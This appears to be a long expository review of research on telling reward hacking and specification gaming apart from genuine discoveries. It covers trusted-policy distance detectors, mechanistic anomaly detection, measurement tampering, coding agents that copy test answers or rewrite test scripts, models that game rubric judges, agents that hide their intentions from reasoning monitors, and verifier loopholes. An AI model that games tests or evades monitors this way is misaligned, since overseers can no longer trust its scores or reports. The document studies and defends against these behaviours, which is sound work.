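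Another precaution is to keep some measures out of the reward. Feng and colleagues wrote programs to detect themes that chess players find beautiful, such as sacrifices, and ran them only after the model had generated its positions. The themes were about as common as in the Lichess puzzles. Because the model was not rewarded for satisfying the detectors, this is useful evidence that training had not damaged this aspect of the puzzles. The detectors still made mistakes. One meant to find attacking retreats flagged a rook that had moved back only to prevent checkmate.

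Selecting by score after a search is also a weak form of optimization. If somebody ranks a million finished positions and keeps the top 50, any that game the score are likely to be among those kept. Training can also make later searches produce many more such positions, which ranking alone can't do.

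## Flagging policies that depart from a trusted one

An engineer may have an older policy that people have checked and found acceptable. A new policy that would act very differently in the same situations deserves a look, and the size of the difference could serve as a score. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea on policies they had labelled acceptable or problematic. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, is an early and direct test of whether unusual behaviour is a sign of an exploit.

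### The traffic and COVID simulations

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Pan and colleagues trained policies on a "proxy" reward, the specified objective, and judged them by a "true" reward, which represents the intended one. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated environments and trained neural networks of many sizes. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. With four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, so a designer watching only smaller networks would have had little warning. The team therefore proposed comparing new policies with a trusted one, and built a benchmark for this, Polynomaly, from the traffic and COVID environments.

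The main traffic simulation is a highway with an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent sets the acceleration of the others. The designers want short journeys, but one proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp so that the cars on the highway didn't have to brake.

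Suppose 20 cars all travel at 27 metres per second if one of them merges. If that car stays parked on the ramp, the other 19 can travel at 30. The average speed, which is the proxy reward, rises to 28.5, although the people in the parked car never arrive.

Two other traffic tasks use the same ramp but have different faults in their proxies. One proxy gives the wrong weight to part of the true reward ("misweighting"), and the other measures speed only near the merge ("scope"). Another task has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

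The COVID simulation models an epidemic using data from Austin, Texas. Social distancing rules have five levels. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or keep the current level. The true reward covers public health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy leaves out political cost.

### Measuring the distance

To score a new policy, the program runs it in the simulation and stops at regular intervals, every 10 steps in traffic and every step in COVID. At each stop it compares the probabilities that the new policy gives to each action with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the two distances are

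JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))².

The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The second is the Hellinger distance, though many textbooks use that name for its square root. Accelerations are continuous, so the traffic tasks need an integral instead of the sum. Both distances are zero for identical policies, symmetric in P and Q, and at most 1 if D is in bits.

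Suppose that on a day with few known infections, the trusted COVID policy raises restrictions with probability 0.1, keeps them with probability 0.8 and lowers them with probability 0.1. The new policy's probabilities, in the same order, are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies is 0.45 bits and the Hellinger distance is 0.33.

A run produces many such distances, and the program has to combine them into one score. Pan and colleagues tried the mean and the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest. These can rank policies in opposite orders. Here are three imaginary policies in a run of 200 days:

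| Policy | Hellinger distance from the trusted policy | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs sharply on a few days | 0.33 on 10 days, 0 on the rest | 0.017 | 0.33 |
| Departs slightly every day | 0.05 on all 200 days | 0.05 | 0 |
| Departs sharply every day | 0.33 on all 200 days | 0.33 | 0 |

The mean almost misses the first policy. The range misses the third completely because that policy's distance never changes, even though it is the most unusual of all.

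### How well the distances found problematic policies

Polynomaly contains 74 policies, of which 38 are problematic. The trusted policies are small networks, because these had earned a reasonable true reward without exploiting the proxy. The AUROC here is the probability that a random problematic policy is further from the trusted one than a random acceptable policy is.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
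|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, misweighting | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Ramp, scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Ramp, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector averages around 70% over the five tasks, better than chance. But every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and an engineer without labels would not know which to trust. On COVID, detectors score 45.2%, 59.5% or 88.1% on the same policies, depending on the formula. The range formula may do well there because the problematic policies depart from the trusted one mainly on a few important days, but Pan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

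The samples are also very small. Six problematic and seven acceptable COVID policies make 42 pairs, and the three detectors ranked 19, 25 and 37 of them correctly. A detector that ranked policies at random would get 37 or more pairs right about once in 90 tries. The 37 would be fairly convincing on its own, but it is less so as the best result from three detectors on one of five tasks.

Pan and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged policies that are problematic) with recall (the share of problematic policies that the detector flags):

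F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The paper reports each detector's best F1 over all possible thresholds. If the threshold is low enough, the detector flags every policy. Recall is then 1, precision is the share p of problematic policies, and F1 = 2p / (1 + p). The paper omits this baseline, but the class counts are enough to calculate it.

| Task | Flagging everything | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
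|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, misweighting | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Ramp, scope | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
| Ramp, speed instead of journey time | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.842 |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| COVID, political cost left out | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 |

On the first task, none of the three detectors beats a rule that flags every policy. The range also fails to beat this rule on two more tasks, so 5 of the 15 F1 scores are no better than this baseline. The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence has an F1 of 0.706 on COVID, but its AUROC there is below chance. Two of the F1 scores, 0.646 and 0.842, must contain a mistake, because no combination of correct and false flags gives either value when 7 of 23 policies are problematic.

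The COVID result for the range is more impressive. An F1 of 0.923 means that the detector can catch all six problematic policies with one false alarm. Unless some scores were tied, the AUROC implies that this false alarm, an acceptable policy, ranked as the second most unusual of the 13.

### Policies that are unusual and better

One author labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. An unusual policy that was better than the trusted one would count as acceptable, as would a policy that behaved much like the trusted one. The AUROCs therefore measure how well exploits can be told apart from a mixture of ordinary policies and possible discoveries, not from discoveries alone.

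Network size may also have helped the detectors. The trusted policies are small networks and the exploits tended to come from large ones, so part of the distance could be due to size.

The Atari game *Riverraid*, an environment that Polynomaly leaves out, contains both cases that a better test would need. The player flies a plane up a river. The proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, shot less and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Some other agents survived by using a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation carried on. Both kinds of agent would probably be far from a small trusted policy, but only the second kind had found an exploit.

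The COVID policies show how much the choice between "exploit" and "discovery" depends on the true reward. The larger network tightened restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which stopped outbreaks sooner and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. A health official might call that a discovery. Pan and colleagues count it as misaligned because the true reward includes political cost, and strict rules may cause unrest when hospitals are quiet. Removing political cost from the true reward would change the verdict without changing the policy's actions, so its distance from the trusted policy would stay the same.

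The designer's intention also matters in their simulation of a diabetes patient. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the patient wants the safest treatment or the cheapest.

Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective so that agents learn to avoid the behaviour it flags. They warn that agents would then optimize against the detector, as the chess puzzle generator did against its measure of surprise. If the detector used the mean distance from the trusted policy, an agent could keep that distance low by copying the policy on most days and using the exploit on only a few.

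### Asking how the result came about

A discovery may look as strange as an exploit and still succeed for the ordinary reason. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, proposed using the reason for success to tell the two apart. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras and a model that predicts what the cameras will record. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds.) The model may predict the same footage of a diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras.

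The proposal is to first collect cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault, and find the mechanism inside the model that leads it to predict a diamond on camera. Each new case is then checked to see whether the same mechanism explains the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but no longer because the original diamond stayed in place.

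ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles in a strange way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves strange. A detector of the kind ARC wants could flag an ordinary-looking input and ignore a very odd one that the model handles normally.

At the parcel firm, a reported time is normally short because the vans drove for a short time and the trackers recorded it. This explanation holds for the plan that avoids turns across traffic, even if no earlier plan looked like it, but not for the tunnel plan, because the trackers stopped counting. So a test of mechanism could in principle separate the discovery from the exploit, which distance can't do.

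The result would depend, however, on how the firm describes the normal reason. If that reason were "the route is short", the plan with fewer turns would fail too, because it is longer than usual. A discovery often works by a new mechanism, so the firm has to decide which parts of the old one must stay the same.

In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. Filan (2023), in an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, treats the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem. *Returning to ARC*, a post by ARC's executive director, calls the programme of finding such explanations and using them to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet".

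### Real and fake successes

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a test for simpler methods in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They study cases in which a system manipulates several measurements to make it look as if it has succeeded. When every measurement indicates success, they call the case a "real positive" if the outcome is good and a "fake positive" if it is bad. Their AUROC compares only these two groups, so it is much closer than Polynomaly's to a comparison of exploits with discoveries.

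Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger, more complicated untrusted part, in which they may be wrong. The team withholds the correct labels for the untrusted part from the detector, and uses them to evaluate the methods and to train a comparison model whose score serves as a ceiling.

In the simplest dataset, each case is a short Python program with a list, called a vault, that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each carry out some actions. Three measurements then check the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate one because the protector has added a rock of the same hardness and rewritten the functions that report shine and description.

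Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. One of these, the "dirtiness" probe, relies on unusualness alone. It learns to distinguish apparent successes in the trusted part of the data from apparent successes in the untrusted part. In the diamond task's training data, the untrusted part has four real positives for every fake one, so the probe mostly learns to recognize genuine but unfamiliar cases, and the method works only if the fakes are even more unusual.

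On the diamond task, the dirtiness probe had an AUROC of 0.91 with a small code model. A second probe did slightly better, at 0.93, by learning from cases in which the measurements disagreed, which can happen when an attempt at tampering fails. Exclusion fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict overall success without using the untrusted cases that look successful, scored 0.89.

The dirtiness probe did less well on the other datasets:

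| Dataset | What the measurements check | Example of a fake success | Result for the dirtiness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description | A hard rock and rewritten functions | AUROC of 0.91 |
| Generated stories | An auditor's three checks on a company's profit | A forged bank website | Better than simple baselines, but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Three features of a rewritten text | Another instruction produced the same features | Above chance and simple baselines |
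| Function correctness | Five to ten tests of a program | A wrong program passes every test | Worse than simple baselines |

The last dataset is the most realistic. In one of its examples, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number. It passes both tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nothing about this function is strange, and a programmer acting in good faith could make the same mistake. None of the methods beat the simplest baselines on this dataset, though the model was also poor at predicting the test results, which makes the failure harder to interpret.

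The stories are a better test of the difference between strange and fake. In each one, an AI system has to earn a certain profit, and GPT-4 judges what an auditor would find. Roger and colleagues included stories in which the system really earns the money, but by hacking, identity theft or forgery, so that genuine successes would sound like tampering. They also made an easier version in which the ways of earning money usually sound innocent. The dirtiness probe solved the easier version completely and did only reasonably well on the harder one. This fits the idea that unusualness separates real from fake successes best when the real ones look ordinary, though the two versions differ in other ways too.

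An AUROC of 0.91 can also leave reviewers with a lot of work. Roger and colleagues set a threshold for the dirtiness probe that let through 3.5% of the fake diamonds. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, that threshold would also reject about 47% of the real ones. Under the same assumption, a threshold that let through 3.8% of the fakes for the probe that learns from disagreements would reject about 38% of the real ones. Either probe would be acceptable for choosing what to inspect, but would reject too many real diamonds to be used for deciding what to discard.

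The paper is inconsistent about how close the diamond methods came to matching a probe trained on the correct labels. Its main limitation is that Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering methods by hand and kept the datasets fixed, so no optimizer was searching for fakes that the probes would miss. They recommend testing that next, using agents with an incentive to avoid detection.

### Models with two ways of answering

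Later experiments have used models that switch between two methods. EleutherAI, an AI research group, trained language models to answer correctly when a question began with the name Alice, and to apply a fixed but faulty rule, which sometimes gives the right answer, when it began with Bob. A detector is given only Alice examples and must then flag when the model switches to the faulty rule.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder. Detectors could score well on the original version by recognizing a character's name, so the team used 16 names for each character and reserved some for the final test. The team trained the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones.

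One of the main detectors measures how far the model's internal activity is from its average on trusted questions. If x is the activity on a new question, μ the trusted average and S the covariance matrix, which records how the trusted values vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

√[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)].

With a single value, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. A value 5 away from the average scores 5 if the standard deviation is 1, and 0.5 if it is 10.

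Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Type of question | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, five kinds | 86–96% | 98–100% | 89–97% | 100% |
| Populations of cities | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Hemispheres of cities | 80% | 95% | 52%* | 58%* |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74% | 96% | 53%* | 56%* |
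| Science | 52% | 64% | 42%* | 57%* |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

\* Llama had not learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob.

The starred results are not a fair test of the detectors, because there was hardly any odd behaviour to find. But Llama had learned both methods for populations and sentiment, and the average detector was still close to chance on those two tasks. The best detectors look much better, but a user would need the labels to pick them. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all the models and tasks.

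A detector may score well without having found the faulty method. The detectors scored well on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock), even though Mistral barely learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on that task. They may have been responding to something else about the questions, such as a remaining difference between the names.

The team also scored the detectors separately on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer and questions where it gives a wrong one. Llama's best detector had an average AUROC of 81% on the first group and 77% on the second. It therefore detected Bob's method about as well when the answer was right as when it was wrong, as a detector of mechanisms should. But a reviewer who treated every flag as an error would reject many right answers.

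Examining a model's mechanisms has not yet improved detection much. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a report by EleutherAI's interpretability team, describes detectors that estimate how much each part of a model contributes to its answer. None consistently beat detectors that used only the model's internal activity. Detectors did better when they used a whole batch of test questions instead of judging one at a time. Batch detection suits a reviewer who checks results after a search, but not one who has to stop the first exploit as it happens.

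A more recent experiment shows that a model can register something odd without identifying the cause. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers secretly changed words in 19 language models' answers while the models were still writing. Surprisal rose after the change in every model, but almost none could report what had happened. When they did mention the odd word, they gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

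## Language models that game tests and rubrics

Programs or other models often score a language model's work, and the language model can game both kinds of score. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that an agent that can run code has many unintended ways to complete an evaluation task. Most detectors that compare policies or model activity look for something unusual, but a detector can also check for the exploit itself, such as copied answers or an altered test file.

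### Catching exploits in programming tasks

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three checks of this kind on 154 hard contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. For each problem, an agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem statement, a file for its solution, a file of test cases with their answers, and a script that ran the tests. The agent could read or change any of these files, which made cheating easy. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

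For the first check, the team withheld 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. A program that had copied the visible answers would probably fail these hidden tests. The second check flagged any change to the test files. For the third, a language model read the problem and the final code and judged whether the solution was an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt.

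A heuristic here is a program that works on many inputs without solving the problem, such as one that returns 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but don't count it as an exploit, because it may be the agent's best effort. People reviewed the flagged solutions. Converted from percentages to numbers of runs, the results for the three agents were:

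| | Passed every test | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 263 | 4 | 143 |
| Exploit | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Heuristic, or deleted the test script | 8 | 3 | 27 |

Hidden tests are an imperfect sign of an exploit. The middle column contains seven exploits and seven other runs, whereas a perfect sign would have put all 14 exploits there and nothing else. Four of the other runs produced legitimate programs, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so the number of failures might be more informative than a pass or fail.

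Three of the four exploits that passed every test were on "ambiguous" problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. In the fourth, Gemini rewrote the test script, although its program was correct and would have passed the original. The three exploits that failed a visible test were only attempts, since they didn't earn a passing score. Three heuristics by Claude also passed every test, because the test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.

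The file check flagged that rewritten script and five cases in which Gemini deleted the script after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think the deletions came from training the model to tidy up after itself. In all six cases a file had changed, as the check reported, but the program was correct. The check missed the other 13 exploits, which copied answers and did not change the test files.

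The language-model judge did best. On the Codex and Claude runs, GPT-5 caught nine of the 11 exploits and raised three false alarms among the 297 other runs. (The paper gives the total as 12 exploits, but both its breakdown by agent and the judges' totals imply 11.) GPT-5 missed no known exploit on the 145 ordinary problems. Both misses involved an ambiguous problem with an incorrect test case, which the judge could not see. Two of the false alarms were programs that calculated the right answer and then looked up how many decimal places the tests expected.

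These rates may be too favorable. Reviewers closely examined only 27 problems, nearly all because a detector had flagged something, and spot-checked some of the rest. An exploit that every detector missed would probably count as a legitimate attempt.

Contest programs are also short and easy to judge. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with METR's study of GPT-5 on more complex tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found exploits in 18 of 789 runs. Its detector missed 16.7% of exploits and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, a reviewer would have a manageable 50 or so runs to check, of which about 15 would be real exploits and 35 would be false alarms.

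### Three time horizons for one model

A few wrong verdicts can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. METR cautioned that the figures were not robust.

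The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. To see how scoring can make such a difference, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solving 40 honestly, cheating on 30 and failing 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

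If a detector only flagged the 30 runs as unusual, the evaluator still would not know which rule to use, because an unusual run might contain a brilliant honest solution. Counting that run as cheating would make the estimate too low.

### Changing what the evaluator can be fooled by

A more direct test of whether a score is deserved is to change the features that might be inflating it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) do this for both reinforcement learning and language models in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They make controlled changes to a result, such as removing its formatting, and audit the changes to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. If the score depends on the content, it should hardly move.

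Suppose a judge gives an early model's answers an average of 6 out of 10 and two later models' answers an average of 8. One later model has learned to write better answers, and the other has learned to add headings and bold type. A tester makes two versions of each answer, one that removes the formatting and one that keeps it but adds errors to the content.

| | Original | Formatting removed | Content damaged |
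|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 6.0 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Later model with better content | 8.0 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Later model with more formatting | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

Both later models appear to score 2 points higher than the early model. Without formatting, the first is still 2 points ahead, but the second is only 0.2 ahead. The last column confirms that most of the second model's apparent gain comes from formatting, because the judge barely detects errors in the heavily formatted answers. The two models could be equally far from the early one on any measure of novelty.

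An earlier version of the paper included an Isolation Forest on reward statistics. This general outlier detector splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. It could flag a sudden jump in reward, but a real breakthrough can also cause one.

Shihab and colleagues tested the stress tests against human labels:

| | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
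|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 2,156 episodes | 1,200 instances |
| Range of the test | 15 environments, 5 algorithms | 4 tasks, 2 judges |
| Precision | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall | 81.7% | 78.6% |

With language models, about one in four flags was a false alarm, and the tests missed about one in five cases of gaming. The tests also gave warning signs before output quality declined. When the team used the results to correct training, the rate at which people preferred the language model's output rose by 8.3 percentage points, and gaming in reinforcement learning fell by 54.6%.

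The precision would be lower where gaming is rare. If half of the 1,200 instances were gamed, the published figures would imply that the tests wrongly flagged about 27% of the honest ones. With the same error rates but one gamed result in 20, only about 13% of the flags would be correct. That might be good enough for a first filter, but not for rejecting results automatically.

Shihab and colleagues also report that the changes have to be designed separately for each domain. A tester needs some idea of what is fooling the evaluator in order to remove it. For example, removing the formatting won't expose a model that flatters the judge.

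A stress test can also reject a legitimate result. A tester who changed the rule order that Hodjat's multiplexer program relied on would probably have seen the program fail and called it an exploit.

### A shortcut that becomes normal

Like the vibrating robot in the surprise-search example, an exploit in a language model can stop looking unusual as it spreads. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recorded this process step by step. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each answer against a list of criteria, and the model being trained receives the judge's score as its reward. Nobody normally knows exactly which biases the judge has, so the team added one on purpose:

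reward = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instructions and on health questions, with one bias per run. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

The researchers use the clean score to see when reward stops tracking quality. Adding a bias to the reward sometimes lowered quality substantially. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

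The team dated the start of the exploit to the first training step at which the bonus had raised the average reward by a set amount and the shortcut had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. In one of the health runs, where the judge favoured closings such as "feel free", this method put the start at step 91. The shortcut's share passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111.

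The table below shows the effect on surprisal, calculated for each kind of answer from its share at that step. The three middle shares come from that run, while the first and last are assumptions.

| Training step | Share of answers with the phrase | Surprisal of an answer with it | Surprisal of an answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 93 | 20% | 2.3 bits | 0.3 bits |
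| 103 | 40% | 1.3 bits | 0.7 bits |
| 111 | 60% | 0.7 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Late | 95% | 0.07 bits | 4.3 bits |

The closing phrase is a clear outlier early in training but becomes completely normal by the end, when a detector that compared each answer with the model's current output would flag the honest answers.

The phrase's surprisal would stay at 6.6 bits if every answer were compared with the early model, much as Polynomaly compares policies with a trusted one. But real improvements would also look more and more unusual.

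Some shortcuts spread more slowly. In the run that rewarded a rigid three-part format, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. The model had more to learn in this run because, before training, it could produce the format only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The model exploited the least suspicious shortcuts first. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. Within each set of tasks, the more closely a feature was associated with success, the sooner the model exploited it. A reviewer would have had little reason to suspect a friendly closing, for example, because good answers already used one. The model did not exploit self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, until steps 460 and 478.

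The biases in this experiment were artificial, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another 2026 study, found that exploitation also grew during training when the judges were simply weak. For example, the judges gave credit for partly met criteria or for things an answer only implied. Stronger judges reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

### Finding where the shortcut began

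Wang, Hao and colleagues also built a detector that looks for the change itself. It is a language-model agent that reads the training logs, including the prompts, answers and visible scores, but cannot see the clean score or the added bias. It compares early and late answers to identify a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears at different training steps, and then searches more closely where the count rises.

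The better of its two versions missed none of the six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which judged each sampled step on its own, missed three of the six, with or without the scores. This is good evidence for comparing answers over time. A friendly closing is hard to recognize as an exploit in a single answer, but much easier to recognize when it has spread from almost none of the top-scoring answers to most of them.

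The study describes four individual searches in detail, three successes and a "boundary" case:

| Search | Shortcut | Actual onset | Detector's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, health questions | "Feel free" closings | 91 | 91 |
| Success, instructions | Words related to "empower" | 116 | 115 |
| Success, instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 480 |
| Boundary case, instructions | Words related to "empower" | 116 | 631 |

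In the boundary case, the detector mostly compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly flagged the final model as using a shortcut, but dated the onset to the final step, 515 steps too late. This was an exploratory run with a different language model, and the team left it out of the main results. An engineer who used that date to decide which checkpoint to keep would count hundreds of steps of exploitation as clean training.

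The detector sometimes got an exploit's timing right but misidentified the exploit. In the health run with self-praise, one version was off by a single step but labeled the exploit a formatting template. The comparison covered only the six runs in which an exploit developed, so it provides no false-alarm rate. The two runs without an exploit could have provided a first test for false alarms, and a run with a rapid but genuine improvement would be a harder test.

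### Why simple anomaly detection falls short

In their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues conclude that classical anomaly detection, meaning methods based on simple states, how often a system visits them, or fixed rules, is "inherently insufficient" for today's language models. They argue that exploits have moved from visible quirks to strategies inside the model, which detectors can find only by analysing meaning and internal activity.

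Their most convincing argument is about the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model and its earlier version, which engineers often track during training. It adds up all the changes in the model's probabilities, whether good or bad, and a model can exploit a judge with a very small change. Suppose a model does this by ending 95% of its answers with "feel free to ask", up from 1%, and nothing else changes. The divergence is about 6 bits per answer. A real improvement that changes the probabilities of each token (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) by only 0.1 bits adds up to 50 bits over a 500-token answer, so it looks about eight times as unusual as the exploit.

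Some of the newer methods the survey recommends still use unusualness, looking for outliers in a model's internal activity. Detectors of this kind have had very uneven results on models trained to switch between two ways of answering. Another method shows a language model a group of runs, some honest and some possibly not, and the model catches subtle exploits that it misses when it judges each run alone.

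The survey also describes an experiment that supports Pan and colleagues' warning about training against a detector. Researchers used a monitor to check the written reasoning of coding agents. It caught many exploits at first, but once the researchers made it part of the training, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning and continued to exploit the tests.

Wang, Tian and colleagues also warn against judging detectors by a fixed collection of known exploits, because developers may tune their detectors to that collection and miss new exploits. They suggest training "hacker models" that keep generating new exploits for detectors to find. EvilGenie's copied answers and the four added biases in the rubric study are exploits that researchers knew to look for, so a detector that does well on them could still miss one nobody has thought of.

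## Machine mathematics, where a checker can settle the matter

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas a program that passes every test can still fail on an input nobody tried. A computer can check each step of a proof if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which should produce a warning.

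A proof checker makes it easier to tell exploits from discoveries in mathematics than in most fields. However, its kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from the question people meant to ask, and it can't check a proof that never reaches it.

### AlphaEvolve's constructions

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's evolutionary system AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, and an evaluator runs each one and scores the mathematical object it finds. The score measures the object's quality and has no term for novelty or surprise. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known object for most problems and improved on it for several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

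One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets. Take a cube of points with p points along each edge, where p is a prime and a line that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

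points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, plus an error of at most some multiple of p. For p = 101 the new set has at most 266,501 of the 1,030,301 points. If the old set had 101 more, the improvement is less than 0.04%.

The team's confidence came from other tests. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of a set and a proof of it, and the team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction was also close to a known one. After trivial changes of variable, the two differed only in a three-dimensional part of the space, so a distance measure would probably have rated the new one as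 ordinary.

### Loopholes in the verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up. Some verifiers checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. Others relied on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. The team concluded that such searches need carefully designed verifiers.

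One of their problems shows how a loophole of the first kind could work. For a nonnegative function f on the interval from −¼ to ¼, the goal is to find how low the peak of f convolved with itself can be, relative to the square of the area under f. Before the study, mathematicians had proved that this ratio is at least 1.28 and had found a function that achieves 1.50992. AlphaEvolve found a function with a lower ratio, and the cheapest way of doing so cost only a few dollars in language-model calls.

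Suppose a verifier checks that f is not negative at multiples of 0.1. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at every test point, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Halving the spacing would catch this function but not cos(40πx), and a search could easily move from one to the other.

A sturdier repair uses a limit on how steep f can be. If its slope never exceeds L, f can fall by at most 0.05L between a test point and the farthest place it has to cover. The verifier can therefore accept f only if every tested value is at least 0.05L. The slope of cos(20πx) reaches about 63, so its tested values would have to be at least 3.1, and the verifier rejects it. This rule never accepts a function that dips below zero, though it may reject some good ones.

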